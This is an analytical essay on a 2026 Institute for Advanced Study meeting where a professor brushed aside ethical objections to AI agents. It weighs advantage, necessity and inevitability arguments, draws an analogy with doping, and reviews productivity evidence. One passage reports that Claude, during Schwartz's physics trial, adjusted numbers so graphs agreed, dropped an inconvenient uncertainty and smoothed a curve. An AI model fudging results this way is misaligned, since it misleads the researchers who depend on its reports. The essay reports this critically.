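# Competitiveness as a reason to adopt AI agents: the 2026 meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study

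## The meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study and how we know of it

In late January 2026, about thirty people, including prominent astrophysicists, held a closed meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, to discuss how artificial intelligence is affecting science. David Kipping, a Columbia University astronomer who attended, described the meeting on his podcast a few days later. According to Kipping, a senior professor said that AI could now do most of his intellectual work and that he had handed much of his digital life over to AI agents. The professor acknowledged that the technology raises problems for jobs, the climate and privacy, but said the advantage it gave him was too large for those problems to matter. Judging that argument requires knowing who made it and in what words, but there is little record of either.

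The Institute is a private research centre, separate from Princeton University. It has a small permanent faculty and a larger number of visiting scholars, and it awards no degrees. Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and J. Robert Oppenheimer all worked there, which helps explain why a remark in one of its meeting rooms attracted attention outside astronomy.

Kipping leads the Cool Worlds Lab at Columbia, which mainly looks for new planets and moons, and the World Science Festival's profile of him lists deep learning among his research interests. He also runs a YouTube channel with about a million and a half subscribers, according to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, an essay on the programmers' blogging site DEV Community that retells his podcast at length. He stopped building machine-learning models about eight years ago because he could not keep up with the literature, but he does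 not oppose AI and now uses other people's models to proofread papers, find bugs and search for earlier work.

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) that carries out a task of many steps by itself, for example by writing and running code or using someone's files and email. A researcher who gets code from an ordinary chatbot has to run it and report any error back, whereas an agent runs the code, reads the error and tries again. *Expediting Astronomical Discovery with AI Agents* (Ting) describes a system called Mephisto that analyses the light of galaxies in this way from start to finish, repeatedly revising its physical model of a galaxy and building up knowledge as it goes. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol 2026), a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that in September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University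 left an agent system called Denario running on the screen behind him. While he talked, it searched journals, came up with ideas, ran analyses and wrote them up as papers, some plausible and some "obviously goofy".

### What Kipping reported

Kipping had come to Princeton to give a talk, and the following day he walked into the meeting, which had been convened by a senior professor of astrophysics whom he has not named. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* describes a forty-minute presentation by the professor, comments from a historian over Zoom, and an open discussion. The audience included people who wrote Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, large programs that simulate the evolution of the universe, so some listeners knew as much about scientific programming as anyone in the field. The historian called it a historic moment that somebody ought to document, and people laughed, though Kipping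 did not.

The professor first said that AI now writes code an order of magnitude better than people do, and nobody raised a hand to disagree. He then said that AI could do about 90% of his intellectual work, including mathematics and analysis, but immediately added that the figure might be 60% or 99%.

That range is very wide. If AI does a share *s* of a person's work and takes up none of their time, the person can get through at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before, which is 2.5 times at 60%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The professor's range therefore runs from a large but fairly familiar kind of gain to one no scientist has ever had. For any given share, the actual gain would be smaller, because he still had to instruct the models and check their output, partly by having one model check another. It is also unclear what he was counting. A scientist might hand over 90% of the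 tasks, or of the hours, and still do most of the thinking that makes a paper worth reading. The estimate is his impression of his own work, and nobody at the meeting had taken any measurements.

He had also given AI agents control of his email, files, servers and calendar, and he used AI to help screen applicants for graduate study. His main tools were Anthropic's Claude and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and he kept OpenAI's GPT as a backup. About a third of the room, or roughly ten of the thirty people, raised their hands to say they had done the same. The retelling does not include the exact question, so some of them may have handed over everything, as he had, and others much less.

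Somebody asked about privacy first, and whether the professor had at least read the terms of service. "I don't care," he replied, adding, "The advantage is so large that the loss of privacy is irrelevant." A list of other ethical objections followed, covering jobs, climate, energy use and the concentration of power among billionaires. It is not clear who drew up the list. The professor acknowledged every item on it but again said he did not care, because the advantage was too great. Kipping described the mood of the room as "ethics be damned".

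The professor conceded the objections, including those about jobs and energy use, but said they were outweighed, apparently without estimating the size of any of them. In the retelling, nobody suggests how to reduce the harms. "Jobs" may well have meant employment in general. The fear that AI will replace graduate students and young researchers appears elsewhere in the account, largely as Kipping's own.

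The professor's two replies concern only the size of the advantage, not competition with rivals. The competitive part of the argument comes from Kipping's metaphor, in which AI is the forbidden fruit and the AI companies are the serpent. Nobody can take back the first bite, and a laboratory that refuses to bite will fall behind one that accepts. The claim that AI agents give an advantage which nobody who wants to stay competitive can forgo combines the two points, and it goes further than the replies attributed to the professor. He seems to have come closest to it when he described learning to use the tools. He had spent long hours on trial and error, sometimes shouting at the machine in capital letters, and the moral was that most people give up after one bad result while those who persist get far ahead.

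On the essayist's reading, the meeting was meant to get colleagues to adopt AI agents sooner as a regular part of their research. If so, the man who dismissed the ethical objections was an advocate trying to persuade his colleagues, and people in that position tend to speak more bluntly than they would in print. Treating his answer as the considered position of a department, let alone of the Institute, would be a mistake.

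### How far the account can be trusted

The primary source is Kipping's own recording, an episode of Cool Worlds Lab's *Cool Worlds Podcast* dated Sunday 1 February 2026. In a short note accompanying the episode, Kipping writes that he had spent the week visiting the Institute and that one meeting "shook me so much" that he felt compelled to make the episode. Play Podcasts' *Cool Worlds Podcast* page lists its title, "We Need To Talk About AI", and its length, an hour and fourteen minutes. No transcript accompanies the episode, so the wording comes from two retellings, a short report by the news site Decrypt and an essay on DEV Community. The essay is much more detailed and is the source of the professor's replies quoted above.

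Kipping recalled the professor's replies up to four days later, and the essayist then wrote down Kipping's account in polished prose that may or may not follow the recording word for word, so the quotations deserve less trust than usual. The second and more important answer, on jobs and climate, is not in quotation marks, although the essayist insists that the professor "quite literally" said it.

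*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* has other weaknesses as a record. Its closing line puts the meeting in 2025 instead of 2026. It also switches between speakers with little warning. For instance, the story directly below the professor's 90% is Kipping's, from his own work, about an integral that ChatGPT could solve but the mathematics program Mathematica could not. The suspicion that AI companies will hook scientists on cheap subscriptions and then raise the price, or claim a share of their patents, came up over lunch. Several paragraphs on reproducibility, and on models that learn from earlier models' errors, are the essayist's own thoughts and follow an admission that certain things went unsaid at the meeting.

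Some of the claims also become stronger as the essay repeats them. At first the professor says that AI *can* perform roughly 90% of his intellectual work. A few lines later a model "performs ninety percent of his thinking", and further on the essayist asks what happens if models produce 90% of the work, no longer mentioning the 60. The dismissal of ethics is at first one man's answer, but by the next paragraph a whole room of scientists is "saying they don't care about ethics". That larger claim rests on Kipping's sense of the mood and the lack of audible dissent. There was a show of hands about AI agents but apparently none about ethics. People who sit quietly through a talk by the senior colleague who invited them don't necessarily endorse it, and any junior researchers in the room had good reason to say nothing.

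Kipping is a fairly strong witness. He spoke within days of the meeting. He shares much of the professor's enthusiasm, and even said he would probably not work with a student who refused on principle to use AI, so he had no obvious motive to make enthusiasts look callous. Astrophysics is also a small field, and some thirty people could have contradicted him. But he made the episode because the meeting had upset him, and for a large audience. A listener who is upset is likely to remember a shocking sentence and forget the qualifications around it. It seems safe to believe that a senior professor said something close to "I don't care, the advantage is too great", and that nobody objected in a way that Kipping noticed. It is less certain that those were the exact words or that the others in the room agreed.

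Other documents support the essayist's account of the setting. *Speaker* (2026), a sign-up sheet for astronomers who wanted to meet Kipping, lists his colloquium in Princeton on Tuesday 27 January, followed by lunch and several appointments. The Institute for Advanced Study (2026) lists the same lunch, at a university library. The essayist places the meeting on the following day, which would be Wednesday 28 January. The Institute's calendar, *IAS Astrophysics* (2026), shows no meeting on AI on that day or at any time up to May. This is consistent with a closed meeting but is weak evidence of one, since Kipping's colloquium is missing from the calendar too.

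Sokol independently confirmed that the Institute was holding such meetings, writing in *Science* in June 2026 that major institutions, including the Institute, had "rushed to hold meetings" on language models and AI agents. He does not say when the Institute met or what anyone said there, but his reporting from elsewhere makes Kipping's account easier to believe. Astrophysicists used to compare these tools with human researchers in private, but by then such comparisons were common talk in departments around the world. Many researchers were already giving agents parts of their work, from writing code to drafting requests for telescope time.

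Kipping remains the only named witness to what was said. No statement from the Institute or account by anyone else who was there has come to light. The lack of other accounts is poor evidence either way, because astrophysicists have been wary of discussing the subject on the record. When Sokol asked to sit in on similar conversations at the Flatiron Institute, a private research centre in New York, its communications staff turned him down after weeks of emails, telling him that the internal politics of AI had become too fraught. At the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he went from office to office offering anonymity to any graduate student who would talk to him, and one agreed.

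## The argument for adopting AI, premise by premise

One can test the reasoning Kipping brought back from Princeton even without the professor's exact words. It contains three separate arguments. The advantage argument is that the gains from AI agents are large enough to outweigh their costs. The necessity argument is that a researcher who does not adopt them will lose to those who do. The inevitability argument is that adoption will happen whatever any one person does, so abstaining changes nothing.

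People easily shift from one of these to another, partly because "advantage" can mean either a gain over what the same person could do before or a lead over somebody else. If every astronomer gets a telescope twice as sensitive, they all see more, but none gains a lead over the others.

### The advantage argument

The professor's own replies, as *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* gives them, belong here, since both rest on the size of the advantage. Written out in full, the argument runs:

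1. AI agents greatly increase the amount or the quality of the research that a person can do.
2. Using them has costs, including lost privacy, lost jobs, energy use and more power for a few billionaires.
3. The gain is greater than all of these costs together, including those that fall on other people.
4. It is right to do something if the gain from it is greater than the cost.

Therefore it is right to adopt AI agents.

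The argument needs a large gain, but a large gain is not enough. In *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science*, Pattison (2026) reports that scientists on a Harvard panel spoke of speeding up research as much as tenfold. Even a gain of that size has to be weighed against the harms. The loss of privacy is the easiest to weigh because the professor was mostly giving up his own, although his inbox also holds other people's letters. Job losses and climate change harm people who had no part in his decision. His own gain does not make up for their losses, so he would have to show what the extra astrophysics is worth to everybody else.

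The astronomer Cecilia Garraffo, who heads the AstroAI group at the Center for Astrophysics, has offered an answer to that. She told Sokol that what she loves is chasing the truth, and that astronomers should use any tool that gets them there faster and better. On this view, the gain is knowledge, which belongs to everyone. But she would want to "press the brakes" once the models could do more than solve the problems people set them.

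David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, takes the opposite view. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, Hogg (2026) says that astrophysics has no clinical value, meaning that it cannot help people as medicine does, and concludes that its short-term results matter less than the people who produce them. That makes premise 3 hard to defend in astrophysics, and harder than in cancer research. He also rejects premise 4, because he thinks it is wrong to use people merely as a means, however good the overall result. Yet he accepts a milder form of the advantage argument. In arguing against a ban on language models in astrophysics, he asks why anyone should stop a person who has found a faster and better way to do a project. These positions are compatible, because a gain can justify permitting a tool without justifying neglect of the harm it does.

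### The necessity argument

The same essay is the source for this argument, which comes from Kipping's metaphor of the forbidden fruit and not from the professor's replies. The premises are:

1. Researchers compete for rewards that are too few to go round, such as jobs, grants and telescope time.
2. The people who hand out these rewards favour whoever produces more, and AI agents increase what a person produces.
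3. Many rivals have adopted AI agents or soon will.
4. A researcher who does not adopt them will therefore lose rewards to rivals who do.
5. That loss is too great to expect anyone to accept.

Therefore the researcher has to adopt AI agents.

The argument doesn't depend on the research getting better. Premise 2 is about what committees reward, and Hogg gives reasons to believe it. He wishes astronomers treated citations only as a record of where ideas came from, but concedes that committees rely heavily on counts of papers and citations. The quality of a young scientist's recent work is hard to judge, so committees use the counts instead. He expects strong pressure on scientists to use whatever speeds up analysis, writing and publication.

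Some astronomers already describe that pressure. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that AI felt like a wave that would drown anyone who did not surf it. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the deputy director of AstroAI, could imagine turning the problems he now discusses with students into prompts and getting results much faster. He was not sure he wanted to, and said he would find it more rewarding to spend months on a problem with a person than minutes with a chatbot. But he admitted that outside pressure to be more productive might push him to do it.

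The argument fails if researchers aren't competing, if committees read papers instead of counting them, or if so few rivals adopt AI that a person who abstains loses nothing. It is therefore weakest for someone in the professor's position. As a senior academic, he presumably has tenure, the scarcest reward in the field. He still competes for grants and for the credit of being first, but he can lose some of those contests without endangering his career, and a junior researcher often can't.

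Attributing this argument to him is also odd because he was telling thirty other astrophysicists how useful the tools are. Someone who cared mainly about staying ahead of rivals would have kept quiet, unless he saw the people in the room as his team and other institutions as the competition.

### The inevitability argument

This argument has the least support in the record. The essay does mention a "sense of inevitability", but it uses the phrase to introduce a list of Kipping's own working habits, such as pasting error messages into a chatbot. In neither retelling does anyone at the meeting actually state the argument, which would go as follows:

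1. Scientists, and the world at large, will adopt AI agents whatever any one researcher does.
2. The harms will therefore be just as great if that researcher abstains.
3. A harm that a person cannot reduce gives that person no reason to abstain.

Therefore none of the concerns gives the researcher a reason to abstain.

The mood is fairly common elsewhere in physics and astronomy. Hogg told Sokol that many people think it is too late to intervene. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, said "there's no going back" at the panel Pattison covered. But Schwartz's remark is about permanence, and a change can be permanent for a profession while still leaving each member a choice that makes some difference.

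Hogg's objections are a reason not to ban AI for everyone, but they too have no bearing on whether one person who abstains does any good. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) summarises him as holding that a complete ban is bound to fail. In his own paper, he is slightly less fatalistic. He thinks that policing a ban would be impossible, or so laborious that it would take up a large part of astronomers' time. He also objects to a ban because it would violate academic freedom.

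The argument works only if abstaining has no effect at all, and whether that is true depends on the harm. One astronomer's share of the world's energy use is tiny. But if a professor takes on one fewer graduate student because an agent can do the work, he has caused a particular person to lose a place. His privacy was entirely under his control. His example matters too. If the essayist is right that the meeting was meant to speed up adoption, then whoever called it believed that persuasion could change the pace, and someone who can speed up adoption can presumably also slow it a little.

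### Accepting one argument without the others

An astronomer with a private income and a good telescope might want no job or grant and not mind who publishes first. She could accept the advantage argument, because AI agents would help her understand more of the sky, but the necessity argument would give her no reason to adopt them.

A job-seeker with a low opinion of the tools is in the opposite position. Matthew Daunt, a graduate student at New York University, watched the agent system Denario produce papers behind a guest speaker. He told Sokol that even the most impressive of them did not look very useful as science. A job-seeker who shares that opinion can still conclude that he must use such a system if hiring committees count papers, even though he believes it makes astronomy no better and perhaps makes it worse.

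Unlike the other two arguments, the inevitability argument gives nobody a reason to adopt AI. At most, it removes a reason not to. A retired astronomer might be certain that AI will take over her field and still have no desire to use it.

The argument that AI will put its adopters ahead can conflict with the argument that adoption is inevitable. If everyone does adopt AI and ends up with equally good agents, any lead over rivals disappears, and the only remaining advantage is the gain in knowledge. Someone who makes both arguments therefore has to explain how he will stay ahead. The professor's explanation was that most people give up after one bad result, but this implies that adoption is not inevitable.

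### From "it would cost me" to "I don't care"

Suppose the necessity argument is sound, and a researcher who doesn't adopt AI agents will be much worse off. Then adopting them is in her interest, but she still needs a further premise to set aside concerns about the climate or other people's jobs. That premise could be that the gain outweighs the concerns, that nobody can affect those outcomes, or that the pressure on her excuses her.

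Outweighing is closest to what the professor reportedly said, since he kept returning to the size of the advantage. It would give him a justification by showing that his choice was right. But "irrelevant" is too strong a word for a concern that has been outweighed, because there is still reason to limit the harm. A surgeon who has to cut a patient tries to keep the cut small. On this reading, the professor still had reason to read the terms of service, or to keep the agents away from files they did not need.

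If the premise is that nobody can affect the harms, it depends on the inevitability argument and has the same limits. It also blurs the difference between what no single person can do and what no group can do. The astrophysicists in that room could together have agreed on things that none of them could bring about alone. Hogg relays one possible convention, asking a language model only for the kind of help one would ask of a colleague who is not a co-author, and he also insists on disclosure. He doubts that astronomers could agree on a middle way, let alone enforce it, so their collective power may be small, but it is unlikely to be zero.

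Someone who offers an excuse admits that an act was wrong but claims to deserve less blame for it. This reading fits the necessity argument well. The excuse is stronger when a person has more to lose, so a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next summer has a much better one than a professor with tenure. A person can cite pressure as an excuse for having done something, but a speaker who urges his colleagues to do it needs to show that it is right.

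### The same argument in sport

Athletes who take banned drugs have long defended themselves in similar words. Contexts' *Defensive Doping* recounts that the cyclist Lance Armstrong called doping "part of the job" and compared it to having air in the tyres. ProSocial World's *Doping to Win* quotes Charlie Francis, who coached the sprinter Ben Johnson: "It's only cheating if no one else is doing it." The factual premises of these defences are often true. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that an athlete who gains an edge from a drug puts pressure on all the others.

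Most people nevertheless reject the conclusion. *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), an article on business ethics, observes that parents reject the same plea from their children. The bioethicist Kenneth Kirkwood, whose work Contexts summarises, argues that doping in self-defence doesn't even restore fairness, because athletes take different drugs and respond to them differently.

The philosopher Eric Chwang goes further and turns the pressure into a reason for a ban. An athlete who thinks clearly, according to Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, will rank the possible rules in this order, from best to worst:

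1. He alone may dope.
2. Nobody may dope.
3. Everybody may dope.
4. Everybody except him may dope.

He prefers the first rule to the second, so he is tempted to dope when others are clean. He also prefers the third to the fourth, so he feels forced to dope when others do. Doping is therefore his dominant choice, meaning it is best for him whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons like this, they all end up under the third rule, with damaged health and no lead, although they would all have preferred the second. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Chwang calls it a "positional treadmill" and concludes that sporting bodies should ban doping, as long as they can enforce the ban. The pressure to keep up with rivals is therefore a good argument for banning doping for everyone.

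A few writers disagree. The Conversation's *Why is doping wrong anyway?* points out that elite sport already forces athletes into harsh training and strict diets, so pressure alone cannot make doping wrong. An interview in Nautilus' *The Moral Argument for Doping in Sports* defends small, safe doses. Chwang partly agrees, since his argument does not cover drugs that are safe and cheap. On his account, doping is wrong because it combines pressure with harm. Pressure to use a harmless tool would matter little, so defenders of AI agents have to answer the objections about harm, and describing the competition does not answer them.

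The comparison is imperfect because doping breaks a rule that other athletes keep, while astronomers are mostly free to use AI. People disapprove of Armstrong partly because he cheated. Chwang's reasoning still applies, though, because he is asking whether there should be a rule in the first place.

A more serious difference is that doping adds no knowledge, even if every cyclist in a race goes five per cent faster. Chwang contrasts the athlete with a musician who takes a drug to calm her nerves before a concert. Her listeners care how well she plays, and not only whether she plays better than somebody else, so his argument applies much less strongly to her. Research resembles music here, because a correct measurement of a galaxy's mass is worth having whoever made it. Competition for a professorship looks more like the bicycle race. The difference therefore supports the advantage argument,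 which is about the value of the work, but does little for the necessity argument, which is about who gets the job. It would support the advantage argument less if Hogg is right that people go into astrophysics to do it themselves and not simply to learn the answers.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Chwang counts only the damage that athletes do to themselves and deliberately leaves out their families, the economy and the environment, so he can expect athletes to want the ban. Astronomers bear only a small part of the harm that AI does to the climate or to employment in general, and they might well prefer a world in which all of them use it to one in which none of them do. In that case, competition would not be pushing them into an outcome they all want to avoid, and the people with the strongest reason to want a limit would be outside astronomy.

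## How large the advantage from AI agents is

The professor's case for AI agents and the fear of falling behind rivals both start from the claim that agents make a researcher much more productive. That could mean that agents save hours, produce more papers, bring career rewards or add to what people know about the universe. One of these gains may not lead to another. An astronomer who saves ten hours may write a second paper or simply work less, and the second paper may help her win a grant without adding to knowledge. There is a good deal of evidence on hours and papers but much less on knowledge. The advantage argument depends mainly on knowledge, which is the gain that people outside astronomy share.

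### Four problems put to the models

The smallest case is an integral that Kipping had tried and failed to solve with Mathematica. By January 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 had solved it and, according to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, had written out every substitution. A numerical calculation then confirmed the answer. Even a very hard integral can be easy to check this way, because a computer can estimate its value by brute force.

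Alyssa Goodman, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics, wanted to know how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy move. The spin and shape of our own galaxy leave patterns in her data, and her group had failed for years to separate them out. She told Sokol that she asked ChatGPT in spring 2026 and it solved the problem in a few minutes. She called the resulting map the best of its kind by a factor of 100. The group was still planning the papers when Sokol visited, so other astronomers had yet to test the map.

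Matthew Schwartz documented his trial much more fully. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation in particle physics, giving it written instructions and never editing a file himself. The problem concerned the particles produced when electrons and positrons collide, at a point where the usual approximations break down. He picked it because he was confident he could solve it unaided. The leading models all failed when he asked them for the whole paper at once. Claude succeeded by working through a plan of 102 tasks under his supervision. The paper, which contains a new theorem, came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz visited the Institute for Advanced Study that month and writes that it held an emergency meeting on language models soon afterwards, quite possibly the one Kipping walked into.

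Sources differ on how long the paper would otherwise have taken. Sokol gives a year, while Pattison gives about four months for Schwartz alone and up to two years for a graduate student. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz estimates three to five months by himself or one to two years with a second-year student. By his estimates, finishing in two weeks was between six and eleven times as fast as working alone, and 26 to 52 times as fast as working with a student. His claim of a tenfold gain is relative to working alone. That seems the fairer comparison, since a project with a student is slow partly because the student is learning.

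Cecilia Garraffo was less successful. She wanted an exact formula for the shape of spacetime around a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity, an alternative to Einstein's theory. In spring 2026 she tried the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and told Sokol that they "failed miserably". Claude produced an impressive-looking paper, but when she read it she found only existing ideas put in a convoluted way.

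Failures like this quickly become outdated. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger and two colleagues got stuck on a formula for gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. ChatGPT made no progress on it in spring 2025. In early 2026, a newer public version proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal OpenAI model proved it correct after running for twelve hours. Models have improved again since Garraffo's attempt, so her result is a poor guide to what they could do with her equations at the end of 2026.

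These cases show that AI can sometimes save an expert months of work or get a group past an obstacle that had stopped it for years. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people are more likely to talk about a striking success than about a failed attempt. Schwartz, who now runs four or five projects at once with AI, is unusual in reporting that most of the ambitious problems he tries end in failure.

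### Hours saved

Schwartz's figures are also his own estimates, and people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

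The tools in that trial dated from the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial in August of that year, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By February, METR (2026) had found that the ten programmers who had taken part before now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. METR calls this very weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part, so the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

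METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, between February and April about both the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she has not gained a week's worth of value. *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), a news brief, reports median answers of three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. The 2025 trial is a reason to treat even the lower figures with some caution.

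The best figures for scientists are also self-reported. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) found that scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Many of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI. Saving seven hours of a 45-hour week, or about 16%, would let someone do roughly 1.2 times as much work. The professor's lowest estimate for himself, 60%, would let him do 2.5 times as much.

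He may still be right about his own work. The seven hours are an average, and only about half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. Astrophysicists mostly do data analysis and mathematics and spend little time at the bench, so they probably gain more than the average scientist.

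But they too need evidence to test their ideas, and gathering it can be slow. According to Gamble, nearly half of the scientists in the same survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. An agent can propose twenty explanations for a strange signal in an afternoon, but it can't increase the telescope time available to test them.

### Papers and careers

Paper counts do not depend on anyone's memory. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector for abstracts written with the help of a language model and counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters'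 output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, the site that physicists and astronomers use, by 52.9% on a site for biology and by 59.8% on one for the social sciences.

Part of that gain comes from writing English more quickly. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia gained 43.0%, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7%. A senior professor in Princeton would presumably have gained closer to the lower figure. But these figures reflect the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, which mainly helped with prose. An agent that also runs the analysis could raise output by much more.

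Some of the extra papers may not be worth much. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose are more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for papers written with AI. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but language models can now produce it even when the work is careless.

The largest estimates concern scientists' careers. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, going back to 1980. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists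 who used AI became project leaders, meaning the last-named author of a paper, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70.

Most of the period these figures cover came before language models, so "AI" here largely means older methods for finding patterns in data. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of buying a subscription to Claude. A scientist who used a neural network in 2016 generally had to know how to build one, and probably also had good data, a fast computer and capable colleagues. Scientists like that would have published more than average even without AI.

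This problem is called selection. The people who adopt a tool differ from those who do not, so a comparison between the two groups reflects those differences as well as the tool's effect. Selection can arise even from the way a study classifies people. Hao and colleagues' analysis of careers counts scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that uses AI, and such papers make up 0.75% of the total. If those papers were scattered at random, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with thirty papers about a 20% chance. The AI users would look far more productive even if AI had not helped them.

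To reduce the effect of selection, Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers had looked alike. The advantage in papers and citations remained, which suggests that AI accounts for some of it, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Kusumegi and colleagues have stronger evidence of cause and effect because they compare authors with their own past. But someone with three finished projects to write up may turn to a chatbot for help, and the chatbot would then appear to have caused the burst of papers. In METR's second trial, selection probably made the measured gain too small, because the keenest users stayed out.

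### Knowledge gained

Scientists could publish more papers and earn promotion faster without science as a whole advancing much more than before. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so people who use it tend to choose questions for which plenty of data already exist. Later papers that built on the same piece of AI research were also 22% less likely to cite one another, possibly because many people were working on the same problem without talking to each other.

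A wider survey of the literature, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason to worry. It compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the variety of topics in physics stayed flat after 2022, although the number of physics papers grew faster than before. Both findings can be true if only a small share of papers use AI in their research, because those papers can be narrower than the rest without much affecting the average for a whole field. Kusumegi and colleagues even found some broadening, since adopters of language models cited more books and more recent work. None of these measures can show whether a paper is correct or important.

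The closest look at discovery itself is a study of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is not an agent, but it has been in use long enough for its effects to appear. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have so far found no sign of a similar rise in early drug development. Here AI drew scientists towards neglected questions, the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe.

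In physics and astronomy, the evidence still consists of individual results such as Schwartz's theorem, Strominger's formula and Goodman's map. These are real additions to knowledge, even though they don't show up in any statistics yet. Pattison said in April 2026 that AI had sped up research but had produced few insights beyond those people had reached. When people ask Schwartz why he doesn't write a paper every two weeks, he answers that he doesn't see why he should, since he wants to solve harder problems rather than publish more.

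### Speed and checking

The time an agent saves also depends on how carefully its user checks the work. The professor at the Institute began with Cursor because it shows every change to a program beside the old version. As his trust grew, reading the changes began to feel like a delay, and he switched to Claude, which divided a task among several agents and did not show him each change. Some of the speed he gained came from reviewing less.

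Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, and an agent cuts that to one. If the researcher then spends three hours checking the result, the job takes four hours, so he saves 60% of his time and works 2.5 times as fast. If he checks nothing, the job takes one hour, so he saves 90% and works ten times as fast. Both percentages are among the figures the professor gave for his own work. A change in how much he checks could account for the gap between them, even if the agent is equally good in both cases.

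Skipping the check can also lose time. Let *p* be the chance that the unchecked work contains a serious mistake that three hours of checking would have caught, and *H* the hours needed to fix it later. Skipping the check saves time on average only if *p* × *H* is less than three. If fixing a mistake means redoing an analysis and correcting a published paper, which takes perhaps thirty hours, skipping the check saves time only when fewer than one result in ten contains such a mistake. This calculation includes only the researcher's own hours. Referees, who already face a growing pile of submissions, and anyone who builds on the mistaken result also lose time.

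Schwartz's trial shows how much checking a difficult problem could require in December 2025. Claude produced a professional-looking twenty-page draft in three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted numbers to make the graphs agree. In a later graph, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because the uncertainty looked too large, and had then smoothed the curve. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system, which took Schwartz hours to establish. By Pattison's account, he spent more than fifty hours on supervision, and his tenfold gain already includes that time. If he had stopped after three days, he would have been nearly five times faster still, but the paper would have been wrong.

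The professor dealt with this problem by having the models check one another. He would solve a problem in Cursor, test the solution in Claude and discuss it with GPT. Schwartz did much the same and found it useful, since GPT solved an integral that Claude had failed to solve. But he also found a few mistakes that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed, including one in a standard procedure that none of them seemed able to apply correctly. If three models each miss a certain mistake one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in 125 times, but they could all miss it close to one time in five if they learned the same error from the same textbooks.

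Scientists generally do not seem to accept whatever the models give them. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), followed 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work called for more expertise. That figure excludes checks made outside the chat window. In the software industry, reviewers are struggling to keep up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records from 22,000 developers, collected by the company Faros AI, which show that individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent on review and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

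Better models should make fewer mistakes, and at some point it will make sense to check their work less. An expert can already get almost the full speedup on work like Kipping's integral, where a computer can confirm the answer in moments. Strominger and his colleagues had a much harder result, and still spent a week going through the proof, checking it by hand and writing it up. Researchers have to keep inspecting at least a sample of each kind of work to know how much checking it needs, and the professor had moved to a tool that made this harder.

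## When competition forces researchers to adopt

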